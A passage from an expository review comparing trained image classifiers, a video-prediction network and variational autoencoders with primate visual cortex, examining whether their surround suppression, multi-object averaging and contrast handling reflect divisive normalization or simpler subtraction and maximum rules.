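The output unit responds most strongly to horizontal stripes, but a surround that matches the center reduces its response by 80 percent whichever pattern is in the center. A surround that doesn't match has no effect, because it inhibits a unit whose output is already zero, and the ReLU keeps that output at zero. Without the ReLUs, the horizontal surround would suppress the response most for both center patterns.

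The trained networks have the connections this explanation requires. In three example units from AlexNet's second layer, most of the connections to the first layer had opposite signs in the center and the surround. Two layers are enough in principle, but real units only roughly satisfy the explanation's assumptions, which may be why the effect appears clearly only in the deeper network. Physiologists have proposed another explanation, in which the surround also stimulates the center. A surround at the preferred orientation would then excite the cell as well as suppress it, so a surround that matches a non-preferred center could suppress the cell more on balance. Pan and colleagues object that this wouldn't explain why the effect is stronger in deeper layers.

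### Is any of it division?

The two-layer circuit fails the scaling test for division, since doubling the contrast of the whole image doubles its output. A trained network could still have learned something closer to division. To find out, Pan and colleagues kept the surround at full contrast, varied the contrast of the center, and fitted two models:

$$R_{\text{surround}}=\max(0,\,R_{\text{alone}}-a)\qquad\text{or}\qquad R_{\text{surround}}=\frac{R_{\text{alone}}}{b}$$

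The subtractive model fitted better in most layers, especially the early ones, although the researchers concluded that the suppression was not purely subtractive.

This comparison is weaker evidence against normalization than it seems, because the second model divides by the same number at every center contrast. In the normalization equation, a constant surround has less effect as the center gets stronger. The divisive unit in the first worked example had responses of 50, 80, 94 and 98 without the mask and 17, 44, 76 and 93 with it. The best subtractive fit to these numbers has a mean squared error of about 155, compared with about 272 for the best fit with a constant divisor. The test would therefore classify a unit that exactly obeys the normalization equation as subtractive.

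The suppression index is more informative. Division can reduce a response to 1 percent of its peak only if the denominator grows a hundredfold relative to the numerator, whereas subtraction can silence a unit completely once the surround's negative input outweighs the center's positive input. Subtraction would therefore explain an index close to 1 in most units.

The effect of contrast on preferred size is also evidence against division in these networks. A V1 cell typically responds most to a larger grating when contrast is low, and in Schwartz and Simoncelli's model the constant in the denominator produces this shift. A ReLU network without biases cannot reproduce it, because changing the contrast scales the responses to all sizes by the same factor. Biases could change the preferred size, but they didn't do so consistently in these networks. At 17 percent of normal contrast, only the eighth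 layer of VGG16 showed a significant shift toward larger gratings, and some later layers shifted toward smaller ones. Pan and colleagues suggest that the networks may lack the saturating responses that division would provide.

The networks did reproduce another effect of contrast seen in V1, where the orientation of the surround matters less when the center is faint. But the two-layer circuit reproduces it too. With a full-contrast horizontal center, changing the surround from vertical to horizontal lowers the circuit's output from 1 to 0.2. With a center at 17 percent of that contrast, the same change lowers the output from 0.17 to 0. The drop is smaller because the response to the faint center was already small.

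### Textures and noise

Cells in V2, the next cortical area after V1, distinguish natural textures from noise with the same average orientation and frequency content. In *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2*, Ziemba, Freeman and colleagues (2018) recorded from 42 such cells while enlarging patches of texture and noise. Small patches of each evoked similar responses. As the patches grew beyond the cells' classical receptive fields, noise suppressed the responses more than texture did. The average preference for texture, measured as the difference between the two responses divided by their sum, rose from 0.08 to 0.18.

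Pan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 15 families of textures. In most middle and later layers of both networks, noise also produced stronger suppression than texture. One sentence in their results has the direction reversed, but noise has the stronger effect in the section heading, the figures and the discussion.

Theories of normalization did not predict this. A pool that sums squared responses would receive about the same total from a texture and its matched noise. Flexible normalization, which includes the surround in the pool only when it seems to share the center's scale, would probably predict the opposite, because noise lacks many of the dependencies between neighboring parts of a texture. Pan and colleagues suggest that a classifier learns to suppress noise because noise carries no information about an object's category.

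The choice of textures may account for some of the difference. For each unit, the researchers used the five textures it preferred most strongly over noise. If they measured that preference on large patches, they would have tended to pick the textures that suppress the unit least. Ziemba and colleagues also chose textures by the size of the difference from noise, using patches that were large for most of their cells.

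The brain probably produces the effect differently. In V2, the preference for large textures took time to develop, which suggests that it depends on connections within the area or feedback from later areas, neither of which a feedforward classifier has. The classifiers also failed to reproduce another V2 result, that gratings cause more suppression than textures or noise.

### The dependence that remains in AlexNet

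If classifiers learned to remove redundancy, their units should become less dependent on one another. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz (2018), in *Integrating Flexible Normalization into Mid-Level Representations of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, looked for this in an AlexNet already trained to recognize objects. They compared each second-layer filter's responses with its responses at eight surrounding positions. The squared responses were correlated even where the receptive fields overlapped by less than 20 percent. The pairs they plotted also had the bow-tie pattern familiar from simple filters, so training had left much of the shared scale in place.

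They then fitted two kinds of normalization to the responses, without changing the network's filters. The first always treated the center and surround as sharing a scale. The second was flexible normalization, which they had to adapt because its earlier version relied on the symmetry of V1-like filters. Both reduced the mutual information between center and surround responses, a measure of how much can be learned about one response from the other, in 2,032 of the 2,048 pairs. Flexible normalization reduced it further and described the responses better for more than 98 percent of the filters.

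The image patches that the flexible model classified as dependent often contained repetitions of a filter's preferred feature. For some filters, the feature repeated mainly along one direction, while for texture-selective filters it repeated more evenly in all directions. The classifier had therefore left spatial structure in the second layer that a suitable division could exploit.

Dependence was much weaker in the third layer. This could mean that the network removes redundancy gradually across layers, but the original AlexNet also has built-in division after the second layer. Although that division pools across channels at one position, not across space, it could still remove some of the shared scale. Measuring the same layers before training, and in a network without built-in division, would help separate these explanations.

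Depth might also explain why built-in division sometimes helps so little. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz note that the designers of VGG16 found that AlexNet's form of division didn't significantly improve accuracy, and they suggest, without testing it, that extra layers may take over its role. The suppression that Pan and colleagues later found in VGG16 fits this idea. It could equally be that labeling photographs doesn't require much normalization.

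### A network trained to predict

A network can learn surround suppression without labels. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2018) studied PredNet, a recurrent network that learns to predict the next frame of a video, in *A neural network trained to predict future video frames mimics critical properties*. They trained it on footage from a car-mounted camera. Each layer predicts its own input, subtracts the prediction from the actual input, and passes the error upward. ReLUs split the error into positive and negative parts, which separate units carry, and the training loss is a weighted sum of these units' activity.

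This objective gives a reason for suppression. Edges in natural scenes tend to continue, so a network can predict the middle of a long bar from its ends and cancel much of the response. A short bar is harder to predict. The researchers showed each channel bars of increasing length at its preferred orientation. Many units responded less to the longest bars than to shorter ones, as many V1 cells do.

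They then removed the feedback from the representation units in the second layer to those in the first. Suppression fell by a median of 16 percent in the error units and 33 percent in the units that supply the input to be predicted. In macaques, cooling V2 to silence its feedback likewise weakens length suppression in V1.

PredNet's training goal is close to the redundancy account, because it penalizes any activity the network could have predicted. But its designers built the subtraction into the error units, and training determines only what the network subtracts. The length experiment also compares a trained network with and without feedback, so it doesn't show how much suppression the architecture would produce with random weights.

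### Which predictions hold?

The redundancy account predicts that units with similar tuning should suppress each other most, and the trained classifiers show this pattern. But this prediction doesn't distinguish between theories. PredNet follows similar logic with subtraction, and *Stabilized Supralinear Network Model of Responses to Surround Stimuli* (Obeid and Miller, 2025) reproduces orientation-dependent suppression in V1 with a recurrent circuit model. The classifiers match the predictions specific to division less well, especially the change in preferred size with contrast.

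Flexible normalization has mixed success. It predicts that suppression should depend on the relationship between center and surround, and the later layers of VGG16 behave this way. But *Cortical Surround Interactions and Perceptual Salience via Natural Scene Statistics* (Coen-Cagli, Dayan and Schwartz, 2012) ties the surround's influence to its statistical dependence on the center, which varies with position as well as similarity. Edges usually continue along their own direction, so patches at the two ends of a bar should matter more than patches beside it. In V1, patches with the preferred orientation do suppress most at the ends. Position made only a small difference in the classifiers. When the patches were perpendicular to the center, the strongest suppression also came from the wrong positions in most layers. Pan and colleagues suggest that recognizing objects may not require this kind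 of dependence.

V1 itself may not follow the similarity rule beyond gratings. Fu, Shrinivasan and colleagues tested this directly in *Pattern completion and disruption characterize contextual modulation in mouse visual cortex*. They fitted convolutional networks to recordings from mouse V1, used the networks to design surrounds for each neuron's preferred center, and showed these images to the mice. The response tended to rise when the surround continued the central pattern as a natural scene would, and it fell when the surround disrupted the pattern. The same networks predicted the usual result for gratings, so an experiment with gratings alone would have missed the difference.

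This seems to conflict with the results from classifiers, where facilitating surrounds usually looked unlike the center. The two results may be compatible, since a surround can share the center's colors and line shapes without continuing its contours. Measuring similarity and continuity the same way in both sets of images would settle whether they are.

None of these experiments shows why a classifier learns surround suppression. Pan and colleagues suspect it arises from dependencies in natural images, but did not retrain their networks on images without those dependencies.

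## Do image classifiers average their responses to several objects?

The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the highest stage of the object-recognition pathway in the monkey brain. If an IT neuron fires at 40 spikes per second to one object and at 10 to another, it usually fires at close to the average, 25, when both are shown together. Zoccolan, Cox and DiCarlo (2005), in *Multiple Object Response Normalization in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex*, found this in 79 responsive neurons from three macaques. They flashed objects for a tenth of a second near the center of gaze, either alone or in groups of two or three.

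Plotting the response to a pair of objects against the sum of the responses to each object alone would give a line with a slope of 1 if the responses added, and 1/2 if they averaged. For triplets, averaging would give a slope of 1/3. The measured slopes were 0.55 for pairs and 0.37 for triplets. Objects that evoked no response when shown alone still lowered the response to a preferred object, much as a mask does in V1.

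A neuron that responded to a pair as it would to the more effective object alone would produce a similar plot. The pair responses correlated at 0.91 with the larger single response and at 0.92 with the sum of the two. To distinguish this maximum rule from averaging, Zoccolan and colleagues divided each pair response by the larger single response, using pairs in which the weaker object evoked less than half the response of the stronger one. For these pairs, the maximum rule predicts a ratio of 1 and averaging predicts about 0.68. The median ratio was 0.70, and only 8 of 64 neurons behaved roughly as the maximum rule predicts.

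An average response could also arise if the monkey attended to one object on half the trials and to the other on the rest. The variance of the spike counts across trials would then be 1.24 times their mean. The measured ratio was 1.05, slightly below the 1.13 for single objects.

### The same test in VGG-16

In *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations*, Jacob, Pramod and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment in VGG-16, which has no built-in division before its softmax. They placed 49 grayscale objects at each of three locations, which gave 147 single-object images, and added 200 random pairs and 200 random triplets.

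Averaging is meaningful only for a unit that all the objects can affect. Jacob and colleagues therefore kept a unit only if, at each of the three locations, its response depended on which object was there. Units first passed this test in the tenth convolutional layer, which is layer 23 in the paper's numbering because every operation counts as a separate layer. In layer 37, which computes the category scores just before the softmax, the slopes were 0.60 for pairs and 0.42 for triplets.

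The slopes fell almost steadily through the later layers toward the values in IT. Wider receptive fields could explain part of this trend. A unit passes the selection test even if objects at one location barely affect it. If such a unit responds at 10 to an object in the middle of its receptive field and at 0.1 to one at the edge, its response to both will be about 10, or 99 percent of the sum, even though the same unit might average two objects that affected it equally.

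Jacob and colleagues also report the effect in AlexNet, GoogLeNet and two ResNets. However, the match with IT is loose. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (Tripp, 2016) compared AlexNet and VGG-16 with published IT recordings and found that the networks resembled IT less in their responses to clutter than in how sharply they were tuned to size.

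### Why untrained networks average perfectly

With random weights, VGG-16 gave a slope of exactly 1/2 for pairs, closer to averaging than either the trained network or the monkeys. An untrained unit can pass the test for averaging because it responds the same way to everything. If it responds at 5 to a hammer, at 5 to a dog, and at 5 to both together, its response to the pair is half the sum of its responses to each object. Jacob and colleagues confirmed this explanation by showing that, in layer 37 of the untrained network, any two natural images evoked patterns of activity with an average correlation of 0.98.

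Depth makes the responses of a random ReLU network more alike. ReLU outputs are never negative, so any two patterns of activity tend to overlap. We can measure the overlap by the cosine of the angle between the patterns, which is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are perpendicular. A wide, fully connected layer with random weights and no biases changes a cosine of *c* to approximately

$$c'=\frac{\sqrt{1-c^2}+(\pi-\arccos c)\,c}{\pi}$$

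If two inputs are perpendicular, the cosine between their representations is 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, 0.60 after three, and more than 0.9 after thirteen. VGG-16 has fifteen ReLU layers before layer 37. Most of them are convolutional, so the formula is only a rough guide, but it shows how unrelated images can end up with nearly the same representation.

A slope is therefore evidence of averaging only if the units also distinguish between the objects. One suitable measure of selectivity is the sparseness index, which Jacob and colleagues use in a different experiment. For a unit's responses *r* to *n* images, it is

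$$S=\frac{1-\bar r^{\,2}/\,\overline{r^2}}{1-1/n}$$

where the bars denote averages over the images. *S* is 0 if the unit responds equally to all images and 1 if it responds to only one. Responses of 12, 2 and 1 give 0.74, while responses of 5.1, 4.9 and 5.0 give 0.0004. In their own use of the index, Jacob and colleagues first rescaled each unit's responses to run from 0 to 1. That would turn the second set into 1, 0 and 0.5 and raise its index to 0.6. To catch trivial averaging, the index must use the raw responses of a ReLU layer.

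Pooling many units in one plot can also inflate the correlation, because some units respond more strongly than others to everything. When Zoccolan and colleagues divided each neuron's responses by its response to its best stimulus, the correlation for pairs fell from 0.92 to 0.58, although the slope stayed near 1/2, at 0.44. They then tested the 34 most selective neurons one at a time. Exact averaging, which has no fitted parameters, explained a median of 63 percent of the non-noise variance, compared with 67 percent for the best-fitting line. The same test would be easier on a classifier, because its responses have no trial-to-trial noise.

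Slope and selectivity may be linked, so they should also be compared unit by unit. Zoccolan, Kouh and colleagues report in *Trade-Off between Object Selectivity and Tolerance in Monkey Inferotemporal Cortex* that more selective IT neurons tend to be less tolerant of changes in the image, such as clutter.

### Architecture, data or training?

*Brain-like emergent properties in deep networks* (Rajesh, Jacob and Arun, 2024) tested 32 trained networks for 15 properties of biological vision, including averaging for pairs and triplets of objects. The study varied one factor at a time. Fourteen networks differed in architecture and included convolutional networks and vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Nine differed in whether they were trained on images of objects, scenes or faces. Eight differed in training method, including two methods that use no labels.

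Architecture had the largest influence on the 15 properties taken together, but every network showed averaging. Rajesh and colleagues conclude that averaging emerges from the demands of image recognition. If so, those demands cannot be specific to labeled objects, because face networks and networks trained without labels also showed averaging.

They used a lenient criterion, counting a property as present if its score was above zero. For averaging, they describe the score only as the average slope, so a network that simply added its responses would also pass. They also tested no untrained networks. VGG-16 had a perfect slope with random weights, so a positive score in every trained network doesn't show that training was responsible.

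The networks also differ in their built-in operations. Vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional network modeled on them, contain LayerNorm, which could produce averaging by itself. ResNets end with global average pooling, which averages each channel over all positions in the image. Because the number of positions is fixed, this step adds the contributions of separate objects. A second object that activates a channel as much as the first doubles the channel's average, so some other part of a ResNet must keep the response to a pair below the sum.

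In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) ran a related test on newer networks. They pasted objects onto photographs of scenes to make 300,000 composites, then compared each composite's embedding (the network's final vector for an image) with the sum of the object's and background's embeddings. The average cosine similarity between the two was 0.91 for a vision transformer from SigLIP 2, a model trained to match images with captions. It was between 0.72 and 0.75 for similar transformers trained on labels, and 0.66 for DINOv2, which was trained without labels.

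These scores can't distinguish adding from averaging, because the sum and the average of two vectors point in the same direction. They also need a baseline. If any two images had embeddings with a cosine of 0.88, the score would be 0.91 even if the composite were unrelated to its parts. Zaazou and Thomas note that the embeddings of natural images occupy a narrow cone.

### Division, subtraction or a maximum?

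In VGG-16, division would have to be learned. Suppose the normalization equation holds with an exponent of 1, and each object adds *c* to the pool. The response to *N* objects is then the sum of the single responses multiplied by

$$\frac{s+c}{s+Nc}$$

If the constant *s* is half of *c*, this factor is 0.60 for pairs and 0.43 for triplets, almost exactly what Jacob and colleagues measured. But a maximum rule can fit just as well. Suppose a unit's responses to single objects are independent and spread evenly between 0.36 and 1.64 times their mean. Fitting a line through zero then gives these slopes:

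| Rule | Pairs | Triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Measured in VGG-16, layer 37 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Adding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Exact averaging | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Division with *s* = *c*/2 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Maximum | 0.60 | 0.43 |

VGG-16's five max-pooling layers make a maximum rule plausible, but max-pooling alone is unlikely to select the larger response when two objects are far apart. Each layer pools over 2 by 2 positions, so together the five merge blocks of only 32 by 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide. The fully connected layers then add up what remains. Dividing the response to each pair by the larger of the responses to its two objects alone, as Zoccolan and colleagues did, would test the maximum rule directly.

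Learned negative weights are a third possible explanation. Suppose one object contributes 10 to a ReLU unit's input and another contributes −4. Alone, they evoke responses of 10 and 0, and together they evoke 6, which is 60 percent of the sum. The result resembles averaging only because one object suppresses the unit. Two objects that each contribute 10 would evoke 20 together, whereas averaging would give 10. In IT, pairs with two effective objects fell on the same line as pairs with only one. Jacob and colleagues give one slope for all pairs, so it is unclear whether the same holds in VGG-16.

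Negative weights are the most likely of the three, because Pan and colleagues found evidence that surround suppression in VGG-16 is mostly subtractive. Their results also cast doubt on exact averaging. An averaging unit should respond as strongly to two copies of its preferred object as to one, but the surrounds that most suppressed a unit usually resembled the center. However, they tested mainly convolutional layers, and the later fully connected layers could combine objects differently.

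Varying the contrast of one object would help distinguish division from the other two rules. *The normalization model predicts responses in the human visual cortex* notes that several monkey studies fitted a weighted average without testing the normalization model directly. With division, the object with more contrast should get more weight, as with superimposed gratings. If *s* is negligible and both objects start at equal contrast, reducing one object's contrast to a quarter raises the other's weight from 1/2 to 4/5. With fixed weights, the other object's contribution would stay the same.

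Division also predicts that some units won't average, depending on which units are in the pool. Bao and Tsao (2018), in *Representation of multiple objects in macaque category-selective areas*, studied regions of IT where neighboring cells all prefer faces or all prefer bodies. Many cells responded to a pair as if only one of the objects were present. A pool of face cells explains this, because an object that isn't a face barely activates the pool and so barely suppresses the response to a face. The same experiment in a classifier would indicate which units share a pool, if any do.

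### What averaging could be good for

Averaging seems to make recognition harder, since a second object weakens the response to the first. Li, Cox and colleagues (2009) point out in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter* that objects in the real world rarely appear alone. Zoccolan and colleagues suggest that the loss may matter less across a whole population of neurons than for a single neuron, but they leave open what averaging is for. According to a proposal in lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare, averaging helps the brain represent several objects at once, because the response pattern for a group can be predicted from the patterns for its members.

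Suppose a layer's category scores are weighted sums of units whose response to several objects is the average of their responses to each object alone. An image of a dog gives "dog" a score of 10 and every other category −2, and an image of a hammer does the same for "hammer." An image with both objects gives "dog" and "hammer" 4 each and everything else −2, so the two correct categories still rank highest. Adding the responses would also rank them highest, and by twice the margin. Averaging, however, would keep activity within the range for which later layers have learned their weights and biases, however many objects appear. Its drawback is that the margin shrinks with each additional object, so noise can more easily change the ranking.

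None of these classifier experiments tested whether averaging improves recognition. One could test this by training two networks with the same architecture, one on images with a single object and the other on crowded images, matched for contrast and total object area. If averaging helps recognition in crowded images, the network trained on them should average more while remaining selective, and disrupting the averaging should reduce its accuracy most on those images.

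The closest existing evidence comes from the second part of the study by Zaazou and Thomas, who trained encoders to produce the same embedding for an object whatever the background. They then trained a simple classifier on these embeddings to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using images in which every waterbird appeared on water and every landbird on land. Accuracy exceeded 90 percent even for the worst-performing combination of bird and background. This suggests that discarding the rest of the scene can work well when only one object matters. A network that must report every object can't do this, so any benefit of averaging is more likely to appear in that kind of network.

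## Do generative models learn to divide out contrast?

An image classifier can often ignore contrast, because a photograph's label rarely depends on it. A generative model has to account for every pixel, and contrast changes the pixel values. If the model represents the pattern and its contrast separately, it could recover the pattern from the image by dividing by the contrast.

In *Remedying Uncertainty Representations in Visual Inference Through Explaining-Away Variational Autoencoders*, Catoni, Martos and colleagues (2024) trained two nearly identical models on patches of natural images. One showed little sign of division. In the other, they added a single multiplication to the network that produces images, and the network that interprets images learned to divide.

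### The variational autoencoder

Both models are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which describe each image by a list of hidden variables called latents. A VAE's decoder network turns latent values into an image, and its encoder network estimates which latent values could have produced a given image. Several combinations may fit, so the encoder gives a mean and a variance for each latent instead of a single value. Its output approximates the posterior, which is the probability of each latent value given the image. The prior is the distribution that the model assumes before it receives an image. It usually treats the latents as independent, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

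Training adjusts both networks to minimize

$$-\mathbb{E}_{q(u\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid u)\big]+\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(u\mid x)\,\|\,p(u)\big)$$

Here *x* is the image, *u* the latents, *q* the encoder's estimate of the posterior, and *p*(*u*) the prior. The first term measures reconstruction error. The model draws latent values from *q*, decodes them, and compares the result with *x*. If the model's pixel noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this term is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant.

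The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimated posterior is from the prior, and β sets its weight. For one Gaussian latent with mean *m* and variance *v*, it equals ½(*m*² + *v* − ln *v* − 1). This is zero when the encoder returns the prior and about 2.7 when it returns a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1. A confident estimate therefore raises the loss unless it improves the reconstruction enough to compensate. For a blank image, the loss is lowest when the encoder returns the prior.

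### Why a shared scale calls for division

Suppose that the decoder is linear, so each image is a weighted sum of fixed patterns, one for each latent, plus noise. The standard model and the Gaussian scale mixture then differ by one factor:

$$x=Au+\text{noise}\qquad\text{or}\qquad x=z\,Au+\text{noise}$$

The columns of *A* are the patterns, and *z* is a positive scale that all the latents share. A stronger image requires larger latents in the first model, whereas a larger *z* is enough in the second. Sanchez Giraldo and Schwartz note that inferring *u* in the second model leads to an operation similar to divisive normalization.

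The simplest case shows why. Let the patterns be perpendicular to one another and of length 1, let the prior be Gaussian, and let *L_i* be the linear response, the sum of the products of image and pattern *i* over all pixels. Without a shared scale, the exact posterior for each latent has

$$m_i=\frac{L_i}{1+\sigma^2},\qquad v=\frac{\sigma^2}{1+\sigma^2}$$

The mean grows in proportion to the image, and the variance is the same for every image. If there is a shared scale and we know its value, the posterior has

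$$m_i=\frac{z\,L_i}{z^2+\sigma^2},\qquad v=\frac{\sigma^2}{z^2+\sigma^2}$$

Now take a latent whose true value is 1 and raise the contrast of the image, with σ = 0.4 and *z* equal to the contrast:

| Contrast | Mean, no shared scale | Variance, no shared scale | Mean, shared scale | Variance, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.4 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
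| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1.6 | 1.38 | 0.14 | 0.94 | 0.06 |

With a shared scale, the mean levels off at the true value and the uncertainty falls as the image gets clearer. At contrast *c*, the mean is *c*²/(*c*² + σ²), which is the normalization equation with an exponent of 2. The noise level σ replaces the constant in the denominator, so the response reaches half its maximum when the signal is as strong as the noise.

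The encoder has to estimate *z* from the image. As in the Gaussian scale mixture, the average of the squared linear responses can provide this estimate when the image is much stronger than the noise. We should therefore expect an encoder trained with a shared scale to learn to divide by pooled activity, but we have no reason to expect this otherwise.

### One multiplication in the decoder

Catoni and colleagues tested this on grayscale patches of 40 by 40 pixels, using 640,000 for training and validation and 64,000 for testing. Both models had 1,800 latents, a linear decoder, and an assumed pixel noise of 0.4. The prior was a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero than a Gaussian and so favors having few latents active. The encoder had two fully connected hidden layers with softplus units, a smooth version of the ReLU. It had no built-in division, so any divisive normalization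 in its output would have to be learned.

The second model, which Catoni and colleagues call the Explaining-Away VAE, made one of its 1,800 latents, *z*, positive and multiplied the decoder's entire output by it. The name refers to reasoning in which one cause, here a large *z*, makes others unnecessary.

Both models reconstructed the patches successfully, and most of their useful latents had localized, oriented filters like those of V1 cells. In both models, the posterior means moved further from zero as the contrast of test patches, measured as the standard deviation of their pixel values, rose. The standard model's posterior variance did not fall with contrast, and for nearly blank patches it remained different from the prior's. In the scaled model, posterior variance fell as contrast rose. When contrast was below the assumed noise level, the variance returned to the prior's and the inferred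 scale was close to zero.

The result was similar whether the scale variable had a log-normal or a gamma distribution. In the gamma version, a separate encoder inferred the scale, so the main encoder couldn't reuse the other's estimate of contrast.

### Signs of division in the encoder

To look for normalization, Catoni and colleagues fitted this equation to the posterior means of each model:

$$m_i=\frac{L_i}{\sqrt{\sigma_0^2+\sum_{j\neq i}w_{ji}L_j^2}}$$

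The *L_i* are again linear responses to the image, calculated from the decoder's patterns, and σ₀ is a constant. The pool weights *w_ji* cannot be negative. Unlike in Heeger's model, a unit is not part of its own pool.

The fitted weights were larger in the scaled model. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic was 0.598, which means that at the cutoff where the two distributions differed most, the share of weights below it differed by about 60 percentage points. This difference is large, but Catoni and colleagues don't report how well the equation fits, and they didn't compare it with a subtractive model.

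They also calculated a normalization index for each image by plotting the posterior means of the latents against their linear responses and taking the slope of the best-fitting line. A smaller slope means stronger suppression relative to a linear model. In the simplified example, the slope without a shared scale is 0.86 at every contrast. With a shared scale, it falls from 1.25 at a contrast of 0.4 to 0.59 at a contrast of 1.6.

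The trained models differed in much the same way. In the scaled model, the index fell as contrast rose and as the latents became more active. In the standard model, contrast had no comparable effect, and the index tended to rise as the latents became more active.

Division would make the index fall, but so would each latent leveling off on its own. Catoni and colleagues report no experiment with a mask, which could distinguish the two explanations.

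Across 100 random pairs of latents, both models showed bow-tie dependence, meaning that one latent's posterior mean varied more when the other's was far from zero. The difference was smaller in the scaled model. Some dependence should remain even if inference is perfect, because the prior keeps all the posterior means close to zero for a low-contrast image, while they spread out for a high-contrast one. A single scale for the whole patch also can't capture differences in contrast within it, such as those at the edge of an object.

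*Divisive normalization underlying efficient inference in a deep generative model* (Martos, 2025), an abstract by members of the same group for the COSYNE neuroscience conference, similarly reports limited evidence for division in the standard VAE and multiple signs of it in the scaled one. Only the scaled model reproduced quenching, the drop in V1 variability when a stimulus appears, which Aitchison and Lengyel's model explains.

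### What the designers supplied and what training added

The decoder was designed to multiply by a shared scale, and the encoder learned to divide during training. A model without the shared scale lacked most of the signs of division. The two models had the same data and encoder architecture and nearly the same objective, although their training schedules differed slightly, so comparing them is close to retraining one network without the pressure thought to cause normalization.

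Training on natural images was therefore not enough to make the encoder divide, even though filter responses to these images share a scale and the prior favors independent latents. The standard model's decoder is linear, so a high-contrast image requires large latents. If the encoder divided out the contrast, no other latent could restore it, and the reconstruction would have the wrong contrast. Division would have raised the loss, so its absence doesn't mean that training failed to find a better solution.

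A nonlinear decoder has more freedom, because it could learn by itself to use one latent as a scale. Catoni and colleagues trained such models on images of handwritten digits and clothing after multiplying each image by a random contrast. They gave one pair of models only three latents so that they could inspect the whole latent space. The standard model did not learn to separate contrast from content. Images of equal contrast lay roughly on a sphere around the origin, so all three latents carried contrast. In the scaled model, images generated with the same *z* had the same contrast whatever the values of the other two latents.

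These experiments also test contrast more cleanly than the natural patches do, because a faint patch of sky differs from a strong patch of foliage in more than contrast. As contrast rose, the average distance of the posterior means from zero kept growing in the standard models but quickly leveled off in the scaled ones. Division predicts this leveling off, although the researchers fitted the normalization equation only to the models trained on natural patches.

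Catoni and colleagues also tried to fix the standard model without changing its decoder. One method, the importance-weighted autoencoder, draws several samples from the encoder's distribution for each image and weights them by how well they explain it. This allows a more flexible posterior than the encoder can express directly. With 5, 10 or 50 samples, the model's uncertainty about natural patches still did not reflect low contrast.

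The other method was dropout, which randomly switches off units in the encoder. If dropout stays on after training, repeated passes of the same image give different results, and their spread adds to the estimated uncertainty. Dropout did no better than the standard model on digits at either of the two rates tested.

The simplified formulas suggest why neither method worked. Without a shared scale, the exact posterior has the same variance at every contrast, so a better approximation to it would only reproduce that constant uncertainty more accurately. The error is in the model's assumptions, so the decoder has to change.

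### Unfamiliar and damaged images

The shared scale also changed how the models handled images unlike those in their training data. A standard VAE trained on digits turned scrambled pixels and pictures of other things into something resembling digits, with no increase in uncertainty. The scaled model was less certain about them. For a linear decoder with *N* latents, Catoni and colleagues derived an approximate relation that explains this:

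$$z^2\,(N+\log z)\;\propto\;\lVert x\rVert^2\cos^2(x,\hat x)$$

The length of the image, ‖*x*‖, measures its contrast, and the cosine measures how closely the reconstruction *x̂* resembles it. If the decoder can reproduce the image well, the cosine is near 1. If the cosine is 0.5 and there are many latents, the inferred scale is about half what it would be at a cosine of 1. The model then treats a high-contrast image that it reconstructs poorly much like a low-contrast image that it reconstructs well, and the latents move back toward the prior.

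Experiments with digits were consistent with this. When the researchers averaged all the digit images into an unrecognizable blur, the standard model gave a standard deviation of 0.17, about the same as for real digits. The scaled model gave 0.36, higher than for almost any real digit but well below the prior's 1. The researchers also blended typical examples of two digits in varying proportions. The scaled model was most uncertain at an intermediate blend for 44 of the 45 pairs, compared with 14 for the standard model. A classifier given samples of the latents also spread its predictions more evenly over the ten digits when the samples came from the scaled model.

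The researchers added increasing amounts of blur or pixel noise to chest X-rays of 224 by 224 pixels. The scaled model's uncertainty rose as the images got worse, while the standard model's stayed low even after the original image was no longer recognizable. But when both models had learned from small chest X-rays, they did about equally well on digits and clothing, and neither model's uncertainty was close to the prior's.

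None of these results shows that the encoder's division improves its uncertainty estimates. The division and the uncertainty estimates could follow separately from the shared scale, since *z*² + σ² is the denominator of both the mean and the variance. Catoni and colleagues looked for division only in the models trained on natural patches, and they did not disable it. Fixing the encoder's divisor while letting its variance outputs change with the image would test whether good uncertainty estimates require division.

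### Which filters share a pool

Catoni and colleagues report how large the pool weights are, but not which latents normalize which. The redundancy account predicts that filters with similar tuning suppress each other most. Older generative models provide some evidence for this, because they learned pools directly from natural images.

Osindero (2004), in *Contrastive Topographic Models*, studied energy-based models, which assign a number called the energy to every image and treat images with low energy as more probable. In one of them, each filter *j* responds to the image with *y_j*, and each second-layer unit adds up squared responses with weights *W_ij*. The energy is

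$$E=\sum_i\alpha_i\log\Big(1+\tfrac12\sum_j W_{ij}\,y_j^2\Big)$$

where the α_i are positive constants. The logarithm favors pools of filters that tend to respond together. Suppose two filters both have a squared response of 8, and all the weights and α's are 1. If the filters belong to separate pools, they contribute 2 × ln 5, or 3.2, to the energy. If they share a pool, they contribute ln 9, or 2.2. When only one of them responds, a single shared pool contributes the same amount as separate pools would. Grouping filters that are often strong at the same time therefore lowers the energy of real images.

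Learning the filters and the pools together proved difficult, so Osindero trained the filters first, each in its own pool, and then let the pool weights change. The resulting pools grouped filters with similar positions, orientations and bar widths. A pool's summed response depended much less on the exact position of light and dark bars than a single filter's response did, as is true of complex cells in V1.

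In a second version, Osindero arranged the units on a grid, fixed each pool as a small square of neighbors, and trained only the filters. Neighboring units developed similar orientations, positions and bar widths, and larger pools made the map of orientations smoother. The fixed pools therefore shaped the units in them, an effect Ren and colleagues didn't examine.

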